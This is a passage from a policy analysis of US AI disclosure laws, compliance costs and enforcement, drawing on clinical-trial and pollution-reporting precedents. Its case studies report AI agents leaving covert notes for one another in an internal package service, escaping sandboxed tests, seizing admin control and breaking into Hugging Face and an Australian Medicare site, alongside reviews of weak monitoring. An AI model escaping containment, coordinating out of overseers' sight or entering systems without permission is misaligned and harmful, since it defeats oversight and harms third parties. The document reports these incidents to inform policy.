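Most large developers would probably keep their frameworks during that year, since they had them before the law required them. But a company under commercial pressure could drop a promise without having to publish its reasons, and the state could not fine it. Employees might also lose protection if courts read a federal ceiling to cover California's whistleblower rules. Those rules protect safety staff who report a serious danger to the public even if the company has broken no law, whereas the June federal draft protected only people who reported violations of federal law.

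The gap could last much longer than a year. Preemption needs no staff or budget, because any company a state sues can raise it as a defence from the day the statute takes effect. A federal duty often needs an agency to write rules, read reports and bring cases. If the Commerce Department finished its rules late, or a president chose not to enforce them, the states still could not act. The July bill reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law, but they could not enforce duties before Commerce had written their details.

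Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty is in force. The Illinois act works roughly this way, since the state accepts compliance with an equivalent federal system and must update its list if that system stops being equivalent. A federal floor would have a similar effect, because a court would probably find a state duty stricter than a federal one that had not started. Congress could also write the timing into a federal ceiling, so that the industry would get a single rulebook, but only after the federal government had one ready to enforce.

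## What would a federal duty to disclose before release change for a developer?

The three state laws already require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. A federal duty would require much the same documents, but it could change who receives them, how much they must contain and what a company risks by leaving something out.

### Three readers and six kinds of information

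A disclosure law can send information to the public, to the government in confidence or to an auditor. Customers, researchers and journalists can compare published reports and challenge them, but attackers can read them too, so companies have good reason to withhold some details. Officials who receive confidential reports can see those details and may have the power to act on them, though outsiders can't tell whether the officials have read the reports. An auditor can check a company's claims against its test records, but in most schemes the company chooses and pays the auditor.

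A company could disclose which tests were run on a model, who ran them, what they found, what safeguards it added, which gaps it knows about and why it decided to release the model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act printed by the U.S. House of Representatives covers these items unevenly for developers in the Act's middle tier.

| Information | In the public report on the model? | Where else it might appear |
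|---|---|---|
| Tests run | Yes, if the company ran them under its safety framework | Unredacted copy to the Commerce Department |
| Results | Yes, with redactions | Unredacted copy to the Commerce Department |
| Who ran the tests | Yes, the extent to which outsiders took part | The framework describes how the company uses outsiders |
| Safeguards | Yes, as steps the company took under its framework | The framework describes the general approach |
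| Known gaps | No | For the very largest developers, a private verifier's report lists weaknesses |
| Release decision and reasons | No | The framework explains how the company makes such decisions |

Many readers would want the two missing items most. If tests show that a model refuses 98% of requests for help with hacking, a hospital would want to know what the other 2% involved and why the company thought the model safe enough to release. OpenAI's blueprint would require more than the bill on this point. In the text that Khan annotated, companies would have to explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed". A list of known gaps would also help attackers, so Congress might have developers send that part only to the government.

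The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what a report covers. The state laws and the July bill count only harm from a single incident. The June draft had no such limit, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out. If a model acting on its own stole small sums from a million people in separate frauds, the June draft might have required the developer to assess that danger, while the July bill probably would not.

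### Reporting a test and running one

A duty to publish safety test results doesn't require companies to run any tests. A company that ran none could comply by saying so. CSET argued in 2024 that this disclosure would still be useful because the government should know if a developer isn't testing. It also suggested that Congress could specify how officials decide which tests companies must perform.

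The FRONTIER Act would require tests only indirectly. A large developer would have to follow its own safety framework, so skipping a test included in that framework would break the law. Much would depend on how the Commerce Department worded its minimum requirements for frameworks. If it required only "a process" for assessing biological risk, a company could choose an easy process.

The bill also requires a company to list an assessment in its public report only if it made the assessment "pursuant to" its framework. A company that ran an extra test and disliked the result could try to leave it out. The bill's ban on knowingly conveying "a false impression" might stop that, but a court would have to decide whether omitting one test makes the rest of the report misleading.

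Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on July 21, emphasizes testing instead. It would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and leave incident reporting voluntary, according to an Axios report cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Congress could also take a middle course, with a statute that names a few dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and requires each developer to say whether it tested for them, how, and if not, why not. A company could still skip a test, but it would have to admit this in writing by launch day. Officials could enforce that rule before anyone agreed on what counts as passing a test.

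### One release under four sets of rules

Suppose a company earned $2 billion in 2027 and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It plans to give the model to a few trusted partners on March 1, 2028, and to everyone on March 15. The model's training computation is three times the threshold, and the company's revenue is four times the $500 million at which the state laws' heavier duties begin.

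The company's tier under the FRONTIER Act depends on three years of revenue and AI spending. At the middle estimate for 2028 prices given earlier, the final training run would cost about $340 million. If that run made up 10% to 23% of the company's research computing, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, its research computing would cost $1.5 billion to $3.4 billion in total. That is above the $1 billion threshold for a "large" developer and well below the $10 billion threshold for a "very large" one, so the company would need a yearly auditor but not a licensed verifier working continuously.

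The table assumes that Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act by February 2027, so the duties with a one-year delay apply by March 2028. The American AI Security Act represents the licensing bills, and the table assumes its Commerce rules are already in force.

| | Order 14409 alone | State laws alone | FRONTIER Act, July version | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company files | Nothing compulsory; it may offer the model | Framework, report on the model, summaries of risk from internal use, yearly audit (Illinois), ownership filings (New York and Illinois) | Versions of the same documents, under one federal law | The model, with details of its training, tests and release plans |
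| With whom | Federal officials | Its own website and the states | Its own website and the Commerce Department | The NSA |
| By when | January 31 at the earliest, for 30 days' access | Probably March 1, when partners get the model | March 1; the public version can wait if the partners must keep the model confidential | January 15, to be sure of release on March 15 |
| If the filing is late | No penalty | Up to $1 million in each state for a first violation | Up to $1 million a day | The release probably slips |
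| If it is thin | No penalty | Lawful if it includes the required items and follows the company's own framework | The same, but the framework must meet federal minimums | The NSA can examine the model itself |
| If it is false | Possible prosecution for lying to officials | A fine, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith | A fine for a knowing falsehood, with a similar exception | Possible prosecution for lying to officials |
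| Longest hold on release | None in the order | None | 135 days, then renewable, but only for imminent catastrophic risk | 60 days, or until the company follows the NSA's advice |

Under the order alone, a model that hacks poorly isn't covered, so the federal government might hear nothing before March 15, even if the model is good at designing pathogens. If the model hacks well, the company can still decline the review, but it would risk export controls like those the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Such controls have no fixed time limit, and when the department lifted them for Anthropic, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

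Under state law alone, a $1 million fine would be 0.05% of the company's revenue, or what it earns in less than four and a half hours. If all three states fined it for the same missing report, the total would be $3 million, or 0.15%. A company racing a competitor might accept those fines to launch a week early, though it would also have to explain itself to customers and the press. State officials could learn about the model months before release from the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, but these laws don't let them delay the launch.

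The federal FRONTIER Act also sets a maximum fine of $1 million, but each day counts as a new violation. A report 30 days late could cost $30 million, or 1.5% of revenue. Some companies might still choose to pay. The company earns about $5.5 million a day, so a new model that brought in more than 18% of that would earn more than the daily fine. The bill therefore lets the Justice Department, and state attorneys general who have signed up, ask a court to order compliance. A company that defied a court order to publish the report would be in contempt.

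The company would normally file its public report when it gave the model to its partners. If the partners had agreed to confidentiality for security reasons, the company could send the report to the Commerce Department on March 1 and publish it on March 15. The department might already know about the model from the company's quarterly summaries of internal risk. If staff had been using the finished model since November, a summary covering it would probably have arrived by February.

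Someone would still have to notice when a report leaves out too much. The bill requires the under secretary to review incident reports and internal-risk summaries, but not the public reports on models, and gives that official no power to subpoena a company's records. According to *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), the June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, while the July bill provides only registration fees. Outside researchers would probably be the first to notice a missing test.

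The government could not hold back a model just because its report was late or careless. The commerce secretary would first have to conclude that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order served on March 15 could last until April 29, and a final order issued on April 29 could run until July 28.

**Licensing.** MeriTalk reports that the NSA's review under the American AI Security Act could last 60 days, so a careful company would hand over its model two months early. That delay could cost more than a fine. If the new model would have brought in a quarter of the company's revenue, 60 days of its sales come to about $82 million, nearly three times the maximum fine for a report that was a month late. The real loss would be smaller, because some customers would keep paying for the older model and the company could do other work during the review. Unlike a fine, though,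 this cost would apply to every major release, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, propose that every frontier model need a licence based on an audit by an approved independent firm. The audit would count as approved unless the government objected within a set time, a process similar to American merger review. The company in the example would then file an audit report instead of the model, and could plan its launch around a known date.

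Beier and MacCarthy add that none of this would give companies certainty if the executive branch could still use export controls to stop a release by letter. They want Congress to hold those controls to the new law's standards. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure would only partly do this, since officials could still restrict a model for a reason other than catastrophic risk.

### What a statute adds to voluntary reports

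A company can already face legal action over a false safety report. Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims, securities law protects investors in public companies, and the three state laws carry their own fines. The FRONTIER Act would let the Justice Department and attorneys general from states without an AI law sue over the same report. It would also expose smaller developers to fines, which the state penalty clauses do not.

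The federal rule also has limits. The government would have to prove that the company knew its statement was inaccurate, and the company could argue that it acted reasonably and in good faith. The rule applies only to the public report on a model, so a false summary sent to the Commerce Department in confidence would come under the general criminal law against lying to federal officials. It's also unclear whether a false sentence left on a website for 100 days would count as one violation or 100. For the example company, that is the difference between 0.05% and 5% of a year's revenue.

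Representative Jayapal's charter proposal would also hold executives personally responsible by requiring them to certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, Broadband Breakfast reports. An executive who might be prosecuted has more reason to check a report carefully than one whose company might lose four hours' revenue.

Minimum quality requirements would probably be the largest change for a company with a vague framework. Under the July bill, the Commerce Department would have to review these requirements every year. If the department required companies to state a specific threshold for each danger, a framework that promised only "appropriate" precautions would no longer comply. If its requirements were weak, the federal duty would add little to California's.

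A legal duty also removes the option of staying quiet. Under a voluntary scheme, a company has reason to publish good results and can withhold bad ones, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing result means a failed test or no test. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Schiff argues that companies that put safety first risk falling behind those that don't, which makes self-regulation "difficult to sustain". A disclosure law only partly solves this problem. It makes every company bear the cost of reporting, but a company that spends less on safety can still release its model sooner, as long as it discloses what it did.

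Employees would gain a clearer basis for complaints. Today, an employee who thinks a company tested a model badly may have only a professional disagreement to report. If the company has published a list of tests, an employee who knows that one of them never took place can report a specific false statement.

The July bill would not protect an employee who reports a safety incident from retaliation. The June draft barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, as DLA Piper notes, but the sponsors left that section out of the shorter July bill. An employee could still report a critical safety incident to the under secretary in confidence, because the July bill would let any member of the public do so. The under secretary "may" review such reports, whereas the office must review those from developers.

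As models for fixing this, Khan points Congress to the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts, which protect people who report financial wrongdoing, and to California's rules for AI staff. In April Obernolte and Lieu introduced a package of AI proposals that includes support for whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Khan warns that such protection works only if the law defines what employees may report. If employees had to prove that a danger was "severe" and the law didn't define the word, they might lose a retaliation case even if their worry was reasonable.

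After an accident, investigators could compare what the company said it knew at launch, as recorded in its dated report, with its internal messages. Under the bill, a developer would have to keep any redacted material for at least five years, and the full audit report for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. If the example company withdrew its model in March 2030, it would have to keep the audit until March 2035. A voluntary report also creates a dated public record, but no federal AI law sets how long a company must keep the evidence behind it.

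### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers already let outsiders see far more than a disclosure law would require. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

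In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

For a company like the one in the example, the July FRONTIER Act would require much less. An auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed its own framework, and the company could stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. If the audit took place each February, the auditor would first examine the March 2028 model 11 months after its release, whereas an evaluator working on site could raise a problem before launch.

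A written list of tests can't cover questions that nobody thought to ask when the company drew it up, and this limit matters more as models change. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

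Bank examiners are an imperfect comparison, because they work for the government and a bank can't send them away. No federal law stops Anthropic or OpenAI from ending its arrangement, narrowing its scope or choosing a friendlier evaluator. Both companies also let evaluators in voluntarily, so the arrangements are weak evidence of how a less willing developer would behave.

The licensed verifiers that the bill requires for the very largest developers would have some of the same access, with more legal protection. They would have to describe any material limits on that access in their reports, so a company could not restrict it secretly. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore show what a strong version of the law could look like for the biggest companies. A law based on the annual audit would give outsiders less access.

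Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification, praised the bill for licensing competing verifiers instead of writing one testing method into law. It also asked for a fuller range of government powers to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

### What compliance would cost

For a company of this size, the paperwork itself looks like a small burden. In 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that its proposed quarterly reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one person's time. CSET argued that the burden of Biden's reporting rule would be minimal because companies were probably already running the tests.

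The FRONTIER Act would require more than those quarterly reports, including a framework, an audit, an ownership statement and a report on every new or substantially modified model. No public estimate covers the cost of all these requirements. If the example company hired 20 people at $500,000 each, it would spend $10 million a year, or 0.5% of revenue. That is ten times California's maximum first fine, so a company that looked only at the fines would find it cheaper to break the state law than to hire the team. Under the federal act, the daily fines would exceed the team's annual cost after ten days.

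Frequent releases would add to the burden of disclosure. Adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune a model could count as a substantial modification if it called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have to write rules setting that threshold. If the threshold were too low, a developer that updated its model every few weeks might always have a report in progress, and might delay safety fixes to avoid writing another one.

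A single federal rulebook would also save some work. The July bill aims to displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, so the example company could report an incident once instead of to several authorities. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, contrasted the bill's uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Trahan's November revision keeps stricter state laws, so it would save the company much less work.

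The burden would be heaviest for companies that had just crossed a threshold. Khan calls the audit and evaluation duties in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches on entering the frontier tier, and asks who would pay. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would check its tier on the first day of every month, using its revenue and spending over the previous three years. After the law's first-year delay, a company that became a large developer would have 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register.

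The same fines would also hurt small companies far more. The June draft's $50 million revenue minimum would have spared start-ups, but it would also have let a lab with billions from investors and nothing to sell train a frontier model without owing a report. The July bill closed that gap by removing the minimum. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that had trained a model above the threshold would owe only a short report. But if it missed the deadline, it could be fined up to 5% of its yearly revenue for the first day, and up to all of it after 20 days. The bill sets only maximum fines, so a judge could order much less, but it doesn't tell judges to consider a company's size.

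## Would compulsory disclosure make AI releases safer?

A disclosure law can make releases safer if developers test more carefully because outsiders will read the results, or if readers use the results to protect themselves or pressure the developer. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show either effect. Better evidence comes from how well developers kept voluntary promises, how older disclosure laws worked in manufacturing and medicine, and what happened when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in June and July 2026.

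### What developers published by choice

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to have insiders and outsiders try to break their models before release, to protect model weights from theft and to report publicly on their models' abilities and safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for an indicator only if those documents showed it had kept the promise.

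The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only that July, scored lowest, at 13%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero does not prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights well and say little about it. Some signatories were mostly not model developers and had few weights to guard. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which put nobody in charge of monitoring compliance. They suggest that companies publish a report on what they have done to keep such a promise six months after making it. The September 2026 accord does not require this, and its auditors' findings go to company boards. Anyone who repeated the study on the accord would again have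 to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

A broader measure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 indicators covering how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Changes in method explain part of that rise and fall. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies each disclosed new information on about 17 indicators. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators, added low-scoring companies such as xAI, and had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. But scores also fell for companies that appeared in both years, by 29 points for Meta, 14 for OpenAI, 6 for Google and 5 for Anthropic. Some companies stopped publishing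 facts they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs reported how much computing it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

The indicators on testing matter more here than many of the others, such as those on training data and energy use, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many test results but too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the answers can get a high score that is a poor guide to how it would behave on a new problem.

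Several developers also released models before publishing a safety report, or without ever publishing one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

SB 53 now requires a report by launch day for any model above the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as exceeding it. It is unclear whether the law would have covered GPT-4.1, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing it used to train the model. In 2026 the argument has moved from whether a report exists to what it contains. For example, the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, which did have a safety report.

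Even a candid report may not stop a release. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi described Robinson's report on OpenAI's Astra model as full of alarming findings for anyone who read it closely. OpenAI released Astra anyway, and a disclosure law would also have left that decision to the company.

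### Factories and clinical trials

Older disclosure laws have produced mixed results. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required American factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each plant's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The law set no limit on releases, but reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

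Investors seem to have played a part. Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. However, Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so disclosure cannot explain all of the cuts.

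Some of the reported improvement may not have been real. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with the EPA's air-monitor readings and found that large reported drops did not always match them. Factories also stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a set amount, even if they still release some of it. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the apparent fall in Massachusetts. AI laws with a computing threshold have the same weakness, because a model trained more efficiently can fall below the threshold and go unreported without being any safer.

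The American law on clinical trials shows what happens when nobody enforces a deadline. Since 2007, sponsors of many trials have had to post their results on a public registry, normally within a year of collecting the main data. They face fines of up to $10,000 a day if they ignore a warning. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020, *The Lancet*) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% at any time. The Food and Drug Administration had not fined anyone by then, and it sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and organisations running many trials did best, perhaps because they had staff for the job.

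The registry may still have improved research, because sponsors also have to state in advance what a trial will measure. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the trials published before 2000, 57% found a significant benefit, compared with 8% of those published later. By then, researchers had to register their main outcome before starting, so they could no longer look through the data afterwards and feature whichever result looked best. Other changes, such as better routine care for the comparison group, may explain some of the drop.

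No American AI law requires developers to register their tests in advance. A developer could give the government a list of planned safety tests before running them, then report each result or explain why there isn't one. This would make it much harder to leave out an unfavorable result.

### When disclosure works

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure usually fails. Their examples include mortgage papers, medical consent forms and police warnings to suspects. For disclosure to help, lawmakers must choose the right information, the company must present it clearly, and people must read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. If any step fails, the disclosure is useless, and most people facing an unfamiliar choice do not want to study a long document. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add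 that lawmakers like disclosure because it is cheap and offends few people, which can let them avoid harder measures.

Their argument is strongest against documents that lay people have to use. A 200-page system card can be useful even if the public ignores it, as long as specialists read it and act on what they find. Fung, Graham and Weil, in *Full Disclosure* (2007), found that transparency policies work when the information fits into decisions people already make, and when companies notice those decisions and respond. Investors already traded shares of the companies in the Toxics Release Inventory, so new pollution data could affect share prices within a day.

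Reports on frontier AI already have some of the readers that disclosure needs. Researchers, rival developers, journalists and government institutes study every major system card. Investors have been able to react to Anthropic's reports since its shares began trading in November 2026, as they did to the chemical companies' figures. A hospital or bank choosing a model can also compare what developers publish. But a customer that rejects a model is still exposed to attackers who use it, and most people a catastrophe would harm aren't customers who could take their business elsewhere. A report published on launch day also reaches customers and the public too late to affect the release. For this kind of danger, the most important reader is an official with the power to act.

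AI reports lack a common unit. A pound of benzene from one factory can be compared with a pound from another, but two developers' hacking scores may come from different tests run in different ways. OpenAI runs its ExploitGym hacking test without the filters that protect its public products, because it wants to know the most a model can do. A developer that left its filters on could report a lower, more reassuring score for an equally capable model.

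A missing report on a released model should be easy to spot, because few companies train frontier models and they announce their launches publicly. One official could keep track of these releases, whereas checking thousands of clinical trials takes a large staff or an automated tool. Tracking models that a company uses only internally also matters, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, but it is much harder because outsiders may not know the models exist.

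### Hugging Face: a model that nobody planned to release

The July break-in involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Agents running on the research model carried out most of the activity. OpenAI (2026) calls this model an "internal-only research prototype" that it never intended to release, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A law that applied only when a model was released would not have required a report on it, whatever its size.

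A report on GPT-5.6 Sol would not have helped much either. OpenAI gave the model to its first partners on June 26, about two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so a launch-day report could not have described the attack. There had been warnings by then, but neither the state laws nor the July FRONTIER Act clearly requires a developer to include such events in its report on a model.

OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed timeline of those warnings. The agents were working in isolated test environments and could get software packages only through an internal service called Artifactory.

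- **May 12 and 13:** An agent leaves a note for other agents in Artifactory. The next day others begin to find such notes, and the service becomes an improvised message board.
- **May 26:** Agents use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team sees some of the messages and some forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool detects suspicious activity. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that there is no need to stop the test.
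- **July 5:** Responders find that agents have gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI takes it offline, makes repairs and resumes hacking tests on July 7.
- **July 8 to 13:** Agents find another flaw, reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face. They run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories.
- **July 19 to 21:** OpenAI detects the activity, alerts Hugging Face and announces the incident.

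A duty to report incidents might have applied earlier than a duty tied to release. If the June 27 alert had triggered the 72-hour reporting deadline in the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have received a report by June 30, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the 72 hours had started on July 5, the report would have been due on July 8, three days before the attack.

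Both dates depend on OpenAI recognising what it was seeing. The company admits that its incident-response leaders did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages at the time. Its lawyers could also have argued that agents misusing a software service during a test did not amount to a "loss of control". Even with a few days' warning, a federal office might have done nothing, since the bill lets the commerce secretary suspend a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

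The duty might have had more effect inside OpenAI. Facing a legal deadline and a possible fine, someone would have had to decide on June 27 whether the event was reportable, and would probably have asked a more senior colleague. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Better escalation might have led the company to keep its hacking tests paused for longer after July 5.

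A 72-hour disclosure rule would have added little once OpenAI understood what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20, the day after it detected the activity, and told the public on July 21. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also entered other companies' environments, including that of a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs. OpenAI disclosed some of this only as its review continued, so a useful incident rule would also require updates.

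Regular reports on internal models would have had the best chance of covering the prototype. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than an assessment of one model at its public release. It tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month, whether or not the companies planned to release the models.

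The state laws and the July bill call for a quarterly summary of internal risk. A summary due at the end of June would have come between the first warnings and the attack. But OpenAI could have left the prototype out on the grounds that testing a model is different from using it. To close that gap, a law would have to cover any model running inside a company with tools or network access, whatever the purpose.

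### The Medicare breach: 84 days of silence

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The Australian government heard about the incident 84 days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

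The delay had several causes, and a reporting deadline would have addressed only one of them.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Effect of a 72-hour reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not noticed the breach | June 18 to August 11 | 54 | None, because the clock starts at discovery |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | August 11 to September 10 | 30 | Could cut this to 3 days |
| An agency has the email, but the prime minister's office does not know | September 10 to 19 | 9 | None, unless the notice goes to an office ready to act |

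OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it spent the next 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It then emailed a public mailbox the agency used for tips about security flaws. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later and took until September 15 to confirm the flaw.

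A 72-hour duty could therefore have saved up to 27 of the 84 days, and California's 15-day limit up to 15. But the state laws would probably not have applied, because they cover a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The July FRONTIER Act might have applied, but its reports go to the US Commerce Department, so Australia would have had to rely on American officials to pass them on.

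A more useful rule would require developers to notify the owner of any system that their agents enter without permission. Every US state already has a notification law for stolen personal data, but those laws would not cover a breach that exposed only statistics and file names.

OpenAI's reporting policy deals poorly with this situation. On September 16, six days after the email to Australia, the company published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six cases that did not include the Medicare breach. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents affecting a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", with an initial public notice "as soon as possible". There is a good reason to delay publication, since attackers could use the same flaw before the victim repairs it, but this does not justify delaying a private warning that would let the victim begin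 the repair.

The 54 days before discovery are the largest part of the delay. Anthropic's experience suggests that such gaps may be common. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had entered real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

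If the law set a reporting deadline that ran from discovery, Anthropic's report of the January incident would have been on time, even though it came seven months after the incident. A law could also require developers to keep records of what their agents do and search them at set intervals. Anthropic and OpenAI have both now done very large searches, so the largest developers can do this. If OpenAI had searched its records at the end of June, it might have found the Medicare breach within two weeks.

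### What a public report can leave out

Anthropic publishes more about its risks than any law clearly requires. Its *Risk Report* of August 14, 2026 assesses the danger from its models as of July 15, including an unreleased internal model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights the company's disclosure that it had run contractors' conversations without bioweapon filters for 11 months. Anthropic also gave itself a worse safety rating than in February. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further admissions, including a case in which agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

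Even so, the public version gave readers a more favorable picture than the internal one. METR staff read the internal version and published their assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause one, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

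The examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since describing gaps in monitoring could help an intruder. But a reader of the public version could not have known that the missing material was less favourable.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe this review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

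In November METR reviewed the report's section on automated AI research, this time with extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that the risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration of the company's research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers could at least tell that evidence was missing.

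METR had raised similar problems before. It concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR staff read an unredacted report on the risk of a model sabotaging Anthropic's work, including five passages that the public version omitted.

Most of these findings depended on an outsider having access to unpublished material. A federal law requiring only a public report would not have produced them. If the law also required giving the government an unredacted copy, an official would have had to read it as carefully as METR did to reach the same findings.

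### Does disclosure reward companies for testing less?

Critics argue that compulsory disclosure punishes developers that look hard for dangers, because they have to publish bad news that journalists can report and lawyers can quote. Developers that run only a few easy tests have little to publish. Anthropic's disclosure of a mistake with its filters made headlines, which a competitor that made the same mistake and said nothing would have avoided. Vague disclosures have the same advantage, as xAI's framework under SB 53 shows.

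Robinson's resignation supports part of this objection. He argued that the public should look beyond "specific rules or new laws" to the culture inside AI companies. thezvi goes further and says that people who are determined to game a rule will always find a way. Neither opposes laws altogether, and Robinson's job shows that a company's staff can write candid reports while its leaders continue as before.

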